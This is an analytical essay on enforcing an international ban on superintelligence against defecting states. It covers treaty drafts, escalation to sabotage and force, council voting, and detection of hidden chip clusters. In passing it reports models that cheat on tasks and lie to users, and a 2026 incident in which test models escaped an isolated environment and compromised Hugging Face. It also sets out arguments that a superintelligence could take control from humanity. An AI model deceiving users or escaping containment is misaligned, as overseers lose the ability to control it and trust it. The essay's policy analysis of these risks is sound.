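# Enforcing an international ban on superintelligence against defecting states

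## What a ban would forbid and how a state could break it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, but several AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2024, several groups have proposed an international ban on building ASI and on the activities that lead towards it. Any such ban has to provide for a defecting state, which is one that carries out or shelters forbidden AI development, whether it signed the ban, never signed it or has left it.

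A common objection is that a ban would restrain only the states willing to obey it. On this view, if cautious states refrain from building autonomous AI (AI that pursues goals without step-by-step human direction), a rival will build it anyway, and the cautious states will have given up their position for nothing. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives the usual version, that a pause could hardly last because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind the other.

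Supporters of a ban accept much of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest treaty draft so far, estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

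A ban gives a worried government little reason to join unless enforcement makes rivals less likely to build ASI. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if anybody builds ASI, and a 90% chance that a rival will build it regardless. The government faces a 10% risk if it builds and a 9% risk if it refrains, so refraining lowers the risk by only one percentage point and forgoes everything ASI might have brought it. If enforcement cuts the rival's chance of success to 10%, refraining leaves a 1% risk, a reduction of nine points. In general, refraining lowers the risk by p(1 − q), where p is the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds ASI and q is the chance that someone else does. This calculation is crude because it treats every builder as equally dangerous.

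At present q is high. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, although he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence inside the United States and commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

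### Why one violation could endanger everyone

The case for treating even a single violation as intolerable begins with how AI is made. An automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, and no one can tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Existing models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that training does not reliably produce what the developer wanted. They argue that a system with the same defect and far more ability than any human could permanently take control away from people. It might do so deliberately, to stop humans from making a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Either way, the loss of control would extend beyond the state that built the system.

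The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. The world has survived those four failures, but supporters of a ban on ASI believe it would not survive one ASI breakout. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text to the Scher draft, says in its notes that such a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". It was published on the website If Anyone Builds It to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

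Yudkowsky and Soares use the same premise to answer the objection that rivals would defect in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on If Anyone Builds It. They argue that a government that understood the danger would have no motive to defect, since it would be killing itself along with everyone else. They point out that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies. In their view, people who expect defection are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. If a leader does see those odds, they argue, a coalition of major powers should deter that leader by making clear that it will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival.

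That reply works only for states that share the belief. The state most likely to defect is one that doubts the premise, and many informed people doubt it, at least in the strong form the book gives it. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so a majority put it lower. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people warning about AI, estimates a 10–20% chance that it wipes out humanity, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

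The commentator kolaking rejects this picture outright in *The UN Wants to Govern AI. It Can Barely Govern Itself*, drawing on Per Bylund of the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank. Bylund regards AI as capital, a tool with no intentions of its own, and kolaking concludes that the real danger lies with whichever authority decides how to use it. Supporters of a ban can answer that their case doesn't require AI to have intentions in any rich sense, only to pursue some end very effectively. But if Bylund were right, a superintelligence built by a rival state would give that state an advantage, and competing with it would make more sense than forbidding it.

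Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far beyond what governments tolerate from nuclear plants or other hazards, so their case does not depend on near-certainty. That seems a sound reason for a state to restrain itself. It is harder to say whether it also justifies using force against a state that weighs the same 10% differently, and the lower estimates of the risk do not settle that question.

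### What the November 2025 draft would prohibit

A treaty must do more than outlaw "superintelligence", because nobody can safely test a finished system for it. The Scher draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The American bill sets a much lower bar. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Under either definition, an inspector could get proof only once the banned system existed. The Scher draft therefore sets its practical limits much earlier, on training and the chips it requires.

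Training sets the numbers inside a model. The computer runs the model on a great deal of data, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), which specialised AI chips perform in parallel. One Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, and the drafts count any other hardware in H100-equivalents. More training computation has generally meant a more capable model. No one can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, but a developer can state in advance roughly how many FLOP the run will take, so the count is a usable substitute for a measure of capability.

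Under the draft, parties may not conduct training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require prior approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because developers have released the weights (the trained numbers) of many powerful models on the internet. No treaty could stop people from running these models, but it might stop people from substantially improving them.

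The limits are low by current standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, and finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table compares the draft's limits with Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 and Scher and colleagues' estimates for two openly released models.

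| Training computation (FLOP) | Rule or model | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 0.01 |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of existing models | 0.1 |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition begins | 1 |
| about 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| about 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B | 5 |
| 10²⁵ | Scale of GPT-4; the EU AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk" | 10 |
| about 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 500 |

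By 2025, developers had trained more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they use for training, so the newest models may well have used more than Grok 4.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier because nobody knows where the danger starts, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, by a factor of about three each year on the historical trend. At that pace, in a little under six years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what takes 500 times as much computation today. The draft would therefore also forbid research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues call all their numbers best guesses.

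The rule on chips backs up the rule on training. Any linked or co-located set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, and each party would have to place every such cluster in a declared, monitored site within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft originated, compares the amount to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. By the authors' estimate, sixteen chips would need around two years to reach the prohibited level of training. The 16-chip threshold is still a compromise, since smaller clusters are harder to find, and the annotations on *If Anyone Builds It* note that it is double what the book calls clearly safe.

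A state could break these rules by running an oversized training job in a declared data centre, hiding a cluster, or spreading the work over many sets of chips that each fall under the limit. It could also retrain an old model, or pay a few researchers to look for a method that needs far less hardware. The draft counts any AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation as an attempt to build ASI, so the enforcer does not have to prove what the work was for. However, this means that a state could be accused of trying to build ASI over a model no stronger than ones anybody can download today.

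### The kinds of defecting state

A state could join the ban and cheat in secret. It could declare most of its chips and admit inspectors while training a forbidden model on an undeclared cluster. The enforcer's main difficulty would be detecting the violation. Iran set a nuclear precedent by carrying out undeclared enrichment while a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, used satellite images and documents from other states to investigate.

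A state that builds superintelligence openly without having joined the ban is easy to detect, but it has broken no promise. India, for example, never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. To prevent those, they rely on denying non-parties the hardware and, if that fails, on coercion.

North Korea is the standard case of a party that withdraws. It left the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions. It also shows that a state can violate a treaty secretly before leaving it. While North Korea was still a party, the IAEA demanded a special inspection over plutonium production that the country had not declared.

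A government can also breach the ban by failing to control its companies. The draft requires each party both to abstain from forbidden development and to prevent it within its borders. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No ban was in force and the incident was not an attempt to build ASI, but it suggests how a company could do something its government had neither ordered nor noticed. An enforcer would have to distinguish that kind of negligence from a state using a company as cover, because the two need different responses.

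The hardest defector to deal with would be a great power that helped write the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. Under the Scher draft, the United States and China would begin as the only members of the Executive Council, the body that rules on violations, so either could end up ruling on its own alleged violations. Both would also keep large data centres, because the draft allows monitored chips to keep running existing models. This shortens the breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to break the ban. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time because they doubt that governments would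 agree to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, which might extend it to a decade or more.

### The escalation ladder

The draft sets out escalating responses to a violation, from questions to military force. The last three are sabotage, seizure and military force, which the draft calls Protective Actions when they are used to stop forbidden AI development. The draft does not rank these three, so the list below orders them from least to most violent. In an emergency, a party may skip the milder responses.

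1. A party raises its concern with the suspected state and asks for an explanation.
2. The Executive Council reviews the evidence and may request more.
3. Inspectors visit the suspected site at short notice, in a challenge inspection.
4. The Executive Council finds a violation and requires closer monitoring, tighter restrictions or the surrender of AI hardware.
5. Parties cut off AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and impose economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans.
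6. Parties appeal to the UN Security Council.
7. Parties sabotage the programme through cyber operations.
8. Parties intercept or seize the chips.
9. Parties disable or destroy the AI hardware by military force.

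## What the main proposals would do about a defecting state

The nine-step escalation ladder comes from the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. Few other proposals escalate as far, and even the two drafts that include all nine steps disagree about who may order each one. This disagreement matters most when the suspect is a great power or its ally, because the great power may be able to block the penalty.

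### ControlAI and the earlier treaty proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states ban the development of any AI system that needs more than an agreed amount of computation. Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a campaign group that has since become one of the main advocates of a ban on ASI. He based the proposal partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prepare and test emergency response plans and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the cap.

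Under this order of events, a state could break the cap before the inspection agency opened, and the other parties would have to improvise a response. The NPT could give its inspections to the IAEA, which had already existed for more than a decade. No such body exists for AI, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes in its annotations that the parties would have to create one.

A less restrictive approach allows large training runs under certain conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and proposes its own treaty, under which AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) would oversee development above a computation threshold. The review focuses on scientific consensus, standards, audits, verification and incentives. Of these, incentives come closest to enforcement. They work best on a state that wants something from the other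 members, and a government that expects ASI to make it dominant may not want anything they can offer.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building ASI for 20 years. They would ban AIs that improve other AIs and systems able to escape their environment, and require licenses for models above a certain size. National agencies would enforce these rules at home. Phase 1 would add international institutions to prevent rivalry between states or a rogue project from undoing the controls. Phase 2 would develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control.

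Phase 1 of the plan deals with defecting states. ControlAI's summary sets the goal of surviving rogue development, but it doesn't list penalties, give a voting rule or mention force. It does say that states should coordinate their response, because ControlAI considers a halt that one country imposes on the rest dangerous in itself. Most governments would probably agree, but this principle doesn't settle what to do when coordination fails. If a state is a year from ASI and the others cannot agree on a response, each of them must either act alone or accept the risk.

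The plan also includes GUARD, an international AI laboratory, and a ban on competing projects. A member state would have a share in GUARD and would lose it by starting a secret project. The laboratory might also lead some states to defect, since a government that distrusted whoever controlled GUARD would have a new reason to build its own system.

By June 2026 Miotti had named specific tools in an article: export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Governments already use all three against nuclear proliferators. Intelligence cooperation would help to find a hidden programme, and export controls and sanctions belong on the fifth rung of the ladder.

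Another proposal relies on middle powers, influential states that cannot match the United States or China. Its penalties range from export controls to full economic isolation. Isolation is weakest against the states most able to build ASI. A small state cut off from trade with a large coalition would struggle to buy chips or the equipment to power them. But if the same coalition tried to isolate the United States, its members would cut themselves off from the world's largest economy and, in many cases, from the country that guarantees their defence.

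### The book, the website draft and the November agreement

People often treat three texts from 2025 as a single MIRI proposal. The earliest, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September), is mainly an argument about what ASI would do and much less about how to enforce a ban.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rewrites the book's reasoning as a safety case, the kind of structured argument engineers use to justify a decision about a hazardous system. According to the paper, a government that accepted the book's warning would also need to be convinced, before acting, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. The book argues for these two claims "far less fully" than for the warning itself. A reader fully convinced by the book could still have no view on whether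 two states or fifteen should judge a violation.

The annotated treaty on the book's website (the "website draft") sets out the enforcement mechanisms. Its drafters warn that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* shortly before the book came out, Aaron Scher of MIRI presented the treaty as work in progress and said that a forthcoming paper might change its content.

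That paper changed it considerably. Scher wrote the November agreement with David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, all of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They thank Soares for his comments but add that those they thank do not necessarily endorse the result, so quoting the November text as the book's position would be wrong.

The drafts share most of their wording, including the training limits, the 16-chip threshold and the clause on Protective Actions, but they differ on pace. The website's draft advises states against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues offer a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building. A state that started a forbidden project during the early stages would presumably face little more than questions, since the parties would not yet have accepted the later stages.

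The November text also uses softer wording than the website draft. It is an "agreement" rather than a "treaty", and each party "does not develop" ASI rather than "shall not develop" it, although "shall" remains in places. Diplomats usually reserve "shall" for binding commitments. The softer wording may leave room for a less formal pact, which an American president could conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. A later president could also abandon such a pact more easily.

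### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The website draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party would have one vote in a conference that sets policy, controls the budget and considers reported breaches. A technical secretariat would do the daily work of tracking chips and checking what they run. An Executive Council would sit between the conference and the secretariat.

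This council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference fills the other ten by region for two-year terms. The make-up is almost the same as the Security Council's, but no member has a veto. Eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection, so the United States, China and Russia could all vote against one and lose. A minority of six could still stop the council from doing business by staying away, because it needs ten members present.

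The November draft replaces the agency with a looser "coalition", and the United States and China must both agree to every "proactive" decision of its two-member council. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding that a state has broken the ban seems to qualify. Either member may also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the successor to the secretariat.

| | Website draft | November draft |
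|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Council of the United States and China, which may add members |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Both members |
| Finding a violation and calling for sanctions | Majority | Both members |
| Keeping an emergency change to the limits for more than 30 days | Majority | Both members |
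| Amending the text | Every party must accept | Both members, for all parties |
| Non-parties covered | Yes | Yes |
| Rungs provided | All nine | All nine |
| Force authorised | Yes, by any party, as a last resort | Yes, by any party, as a last resort |
| Condemning a misuse of force | Majority | Both members |

The website's notes acknowledge that a central agency requires a great deal of trust, and that governments might refuse to give it so much authority or might suspect its strongest members of controlling it. As an alternative, the notes mention a pact between the United States and China that other states could then join. Scher and colleagues later adopted that alternative because they think nothing will work without those two countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states must approve each change. They expect the two countries to draw or pressure nearly all other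 states into joining.

The November arrangement is probably stronger against a violation by a smaller state with no powerful ally. Two governments with the world's best intelligence services can settle a question by phone, and together they can threaten more than any agency could. A council of 15 would need votes from states with less information and less at stake.

The position reverses when the suspect is the United States or China. Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a hidden cluster in China. Under the website draft, the United States needs seven other votes, and China can be outvoted. Under the November draft, China can block an inspection, a finding and a joint call for sanctions in the council by refusing to agree. Either power could also block action against a state it wants to protect. Neither draft requires an accused member to abstain, but such a rule would matter much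 more in a body of two than in a body of 15.

The United States could still act despite this deadlock, because both drafts let any party take Protective Actions on credible evidence without a prior vote. But the deadlock would block the collective steps in the middle of the ladder. Without an inspection or a ruling, a government would have to choose between its own sanctions, which might work slowly, and sabotage or force. A consensus rule meant to reassure the two powers could therefore push a dispute between them towards sabotage or force.

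The November draft also weakens the check on force after it has been used. The council reviews every Protective Action and may penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. In the website draft, a majority can do so, and the council must report its review to the conference of all parties. In the November draft, the council could not penalise the United States or China for a strike unless that country voted for the penalty. Either power could therefore attack a smaller state and block any formal penalty.

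Enlarging the council would help make it more legitimate, and Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join. But under a consensus rule, each new member adds another veto. If each member had an independent 80% chance of supporting a justified inspection, two members would both approve it 64% of the time, and five would all approve it 33% of the time. A majority of 15 such members would approve it more than 99% of the time. That last figure is much too high because real votes follow alliances, but a majority rule would still approve justified inspections more often than a consensus rule.

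The drafts also differ on who sees the evidence. Under the website draft, the agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it shows all parties enough to judge for themselves. The November draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so that each country's intelligence services can check compliance. Other parties may see sensitive material if the council invites them to a session. This arrangement serves the two governments that most need reassurance. But if they later called for sanctions against a third country, they would be asking other states to act on evidence that most of them had never seen.

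The two drafts also differ on permission for ordinary work. Under the website draft, a state that reports a medium-sized training run may proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, a period the agency can extend. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing. An Indian laboratory training a modest medical model would need approval from both inspectors unless the technical body had exempted such work. Some defections could therefore start as disputes over permits. If one inspector refused for political reasons and the laboratory went ahead, India would be in breach and would be presumed under the draft to be building ASI.

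Funding is a smaller problem. All parties would fund the website's agency, on a scale based on UN contributions, but only council members would fund the November coalition. If one of the two founders defected and stopped paying, the coalition could lose a large part of its budget when it most needed inspectors.

The November version's two-member council seems more likely to be created, but the fifteen-member council would be fairer and better able to judge a great power. A ban that the United States and China refuse to join would achieve little, which is a strong argument for the November version. But that version works as a joint policy of two states towards everyone else, and it provides no collective response if one of the two cheats.

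### States outside the agreement

Both drafts allow Protective Actions against any state or other actor pursuing ASI, whether or not it is a party. They also commit parties to assist with reasonable measures against non-parties, or at least not to obstruct those measures. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to states that join, and would apply sanctions where these rewards were not enough.

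The drafts can settle only what their parties owe one another, for example that China will not punish the United States for stopping a project in a third country. Because they cannot bind the third country, the enforcer needs another justification for acting against it, and both drafts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

The two AI drafts differ from the Chemical Weapons Convention more than their borrowed vocabulary suggests. The convention's council can recommend measures, including sanctions, and can take a serious case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The drafts keep those steps but also let their own councils recommend sabotage, seizure or attack. They are designed to avoid depending on the Security Council, where a single permanent member could protect a defector.

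Taiwan fits none of these categories. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard to join as an ordinary party. Both drafts cite its nuclear arrangements as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could bring its chip plants under inspection.

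That precedent doesn't address the danger of a false or exaggerated accusation. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would hold half the votes on the November council. If China announced that it had credible evidence of secret chip production there, it could present a seizure or a blockade as a Protective Action. The draft forbids using such actions as a pretext for taking territory, but the November council could not condemn China's conduct without China's vote, whereas the fifteen-member council could still reach a verdict.

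### Naming force in the text

Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement could leave force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They mention it explicitly because they regard deterrence as central to the ban and think a state is easier to deter when it knows exactly what it risks. They aim the threat mainly at leaders who do not believe that ASI would kill them. They add that an explicit clause, unlike an unspoken threat, can include limits, such as a ban on annexation and a duty to explain each action in public.

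A simple model shows how credible the threat of force behind such a clause would have to be. Let G be what a leader expects to gain from ASI, L what the country would lose if others stopped the project by force, and r the leader's estimate of the chance that they would. Defecting looks worthwhile if (1 − r)G > rL, or equivalently if r < G/(G + L). If gain and loss are equal, a 50% chance of being stopped is enough to deter. If the leader thinks ASI is worth ten times the loss, that chance has to be about 91%.

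Treaty language can raise r, but perhaps not by much. The clause says that parties "may" take Protective Actions but doesn't oblige them to. Leaders would still have to guess whether the United States or China would attack, and their guess would depend mostly on the enforcers' military power, the defector's ability to retaliate and how governments had handled earlier violations. Whether or not the text mentioned force, a small state near a hostile great power might put r close to 1, and a state with a large nuclear arsenal might put it close to zero.

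The clause would probably do more to improve relations among the enforcers. Both drafts commit parties not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate for it. Without that understanding, an American strike on a data centre in a country friendly to China could start a crisis between the two powers, and fear of such a crisis might stop Washington from acting. An advance agreement lowers that risk. The most useful effect of the clause may be that the defector knows its patron has promised not to retaliate.

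Recent history gives some support to both approaches. The NPT does not authorise members to bomb one another's nuclear plants, yet Israel and the United States struck Iranian sites in June 2025, so a treaty can evidently leave force unmentioned without ruling it out. The targets included Natanz and Fordow, the two sites to which Iran had confined its working enrichment centrifuges under the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016. The possibility of attack had not made Iran give up enrichment, although nobody can tell whether a written threat would have done better.

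Leaving open whether a treaty permits force could lead to a dispute like the one over Iraq. After Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, arguing that earlier Security Council resolutions already authorized them to do so. Russia and China rejected that claim. A similar dispute during a race to stop ASI would take up time and divide the coalition. A clear clause would at least settle, among the parties, whether they could use force in principle.

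However, an explicit clause permitting the use of force might keep states from signing. The United States and China have the most AI hardware to lose, and each would have to accept in writing that the other may attack data centres on its soil. Legislators who would tolerate inspections and export controls might reject the whole agreement over this clause. Smaller states would have even less reason to welcome it, since they could be attacked but would have little ability to use the clause themselves.

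A written threat also becomes a liability if nobody carries it out. If a treaty includes a warning of Protective Actions and none follow a breach, the next defector learns not to believe the warning. The other states can respond with sanctions and still look consistent if the treaty doesn't mention force. Vague language lets a government back down, or offer the other side a way to do so, without appearing to break its word.

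The danger of pretext is harder to weigh. A state that wants to attack a rival for other reasons can use any written permission as an excuse, and both drafts let the acting party judge at first whether its evidence is credible. Scher and colleagues reply that states will do whatever they think their security requires anyway, so it is better to set conditions. That is a fair point about great powers, which rarely wait for permission, but it is weaker for a middle-sized state that would hesitate to bomb its neighbour without legal cover and might hesitate less with it.

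The November text is slightly less blunt, though the clause authorising military action is unchanged. In explaining why chips should be gathered in a few places, the annotations to If Anyone Builds It cite the strikes on Natanz and Fordow as proof that concentrated assets are easier to hit. The matching passage in the November text mentions only that such assets are easier to watch and "disable".

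Explicit wording on force seems most justified between the states that would do the enforcing, and least justified as a condition that every member must sign. Both drafts leave room for splitting their provisions across several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons. The United States and China could put their understanding on force in a bilateral text, while a wider treaty covered training limits, inspections and sanctions. That would make the wider treaty easier to join, but the bilateral text would have to be public to deter potential defectors.

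## Finding a secret AI programme

The escalation ladder begins when a party raises a concern, so somebody has to notice the programme first. A party that cheats in secret will disguise its buildings, buy chips through intermediaries and watch its staff. The other parties have to piece together evidence of the programme from sales records, power use, satellite images, intercepted messages and accounts from people who work on it.

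*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the technical work of enforcing a ban into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips from leaving the monitoring system, and finding the chips that already exist outside it. It compares eight proposals, including A Narrow Path and the Scher draft, and finds that they focus mostly on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three jobs to fail as violations come to require less hardware.

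### How big a hidden programme would be

A training run of C FLOP on N H100s takes T = C / (0.4 × N × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds, where 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is the rated speed of one H100. The factor of 0.4 assumes that the developer can use 40% of that speed, which is reasonable because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, and ten thousand would need about three days. Scher and colleagues give two years for sixteen chips, but they assume the chips run at full speed throughout. A run of that size would break the ban but fall far short of today's best models, so a serious defector would aim higher. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, which would take 100,000 H100s about 134 days.

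Pilz and colleagues' April 2025 figures for xAI's Colossus supercomputer imply about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 10,000-chip cluster would draw about 15 megawatts (MW) and the 100,000-chip cluster about 150 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the larger one at about 130 MW. The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes. Its last column draws on Scher and colleagues for the largest cluster and on Koopmanschap and Barten for the next three.

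| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 150 MW | Transmission lines, a substation, a large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 15 MW | Cooling towers, which are rare on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | 150 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
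| 16 | 5 years | 24 kW | Nothing distinctive |

The same formula gives a rough breakout time for a state that expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips for forbidden work. A million H100s could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 15 days. If ASI needed a hundred times as much, the run would take about four years. Nobody knows the right multiple, so the other parties can't tell whether they would have weeks or years to respond.

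### Chip sales and production records

Chips are easier to follow than data centres because few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors who count chips at the factory and follow each one to a declared site would notice if any failed to arrive. MIRI recommends tracking chips first for this reason, and because many data centres don't train AI.

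The weak point is the chips that have already been sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could probably trace many of these, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A tenth of that number, about 100,000 chips, could repeat the Grok-3 training run in 134 days if they were as fast as H100s.

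Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large sites.

Smuggled chips are even harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that the smuggling continues even though Beijing appears to favour Chinese-made chips, even if this causes shortages. Chips made and sold inside China create a different problem for the enforcer because they never appear in an American company's export records. Outsiders would have to rely on the books of firms such as Huawei or on access to their plants, and a government that planned to cheat could falsify those books before the ban took effect.

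A chip could also report its own location by signing messages with a secret key built into it. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could get past current security, extract the key and fake the location. Owners could also refuse to install the necessary software. Location reports would therefore be more useful against smugglers and careless companies than against a government.

Tracking becomes more effective once the ban is in force. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a defector can hide only chips made earlier, and it cannot legally replace those that fail. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that no state could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The danger is therefore greatest at the beginning, when many existing chips are still undeclared.

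The Scher draft is inconsistent about how long that period would last. The main text allows 120 days. Under the appendix's timeline, parties would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth day, 100 by the hundredth day, and about 16 only in the second year. A state caught with small undeclared clusters after 18 months could plausibly claim that it had not found them yet.

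### Electricity, heat and satellite images

Almost all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove from the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates a site's power from that equipment. Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images and count the units and their fans.

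Large data centres are easier to find in satellite images than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a detection program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Cooling probably explains the difference. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10,000-chip data centre could fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers looks odd on a site that small. A 1,000-chip site can use the same chillers as an office block. The test was small, and it used public images, so intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites.

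A Narrow Path would forbid clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is roughly the size that satellites can find. Satellites are of little use for enforcing its licensing rule, which covers clusters down to about 100 H100s, or the rule in the 2025 drafts that anything above 16 be monitored.

Electricity records can reveal a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night, but many innocent buildings have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, enough to power 50,000 H100s. A state could put its cluster inside a mine or an aluminium smelter, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter. The suspected state would also control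 the utilities that provide the records.

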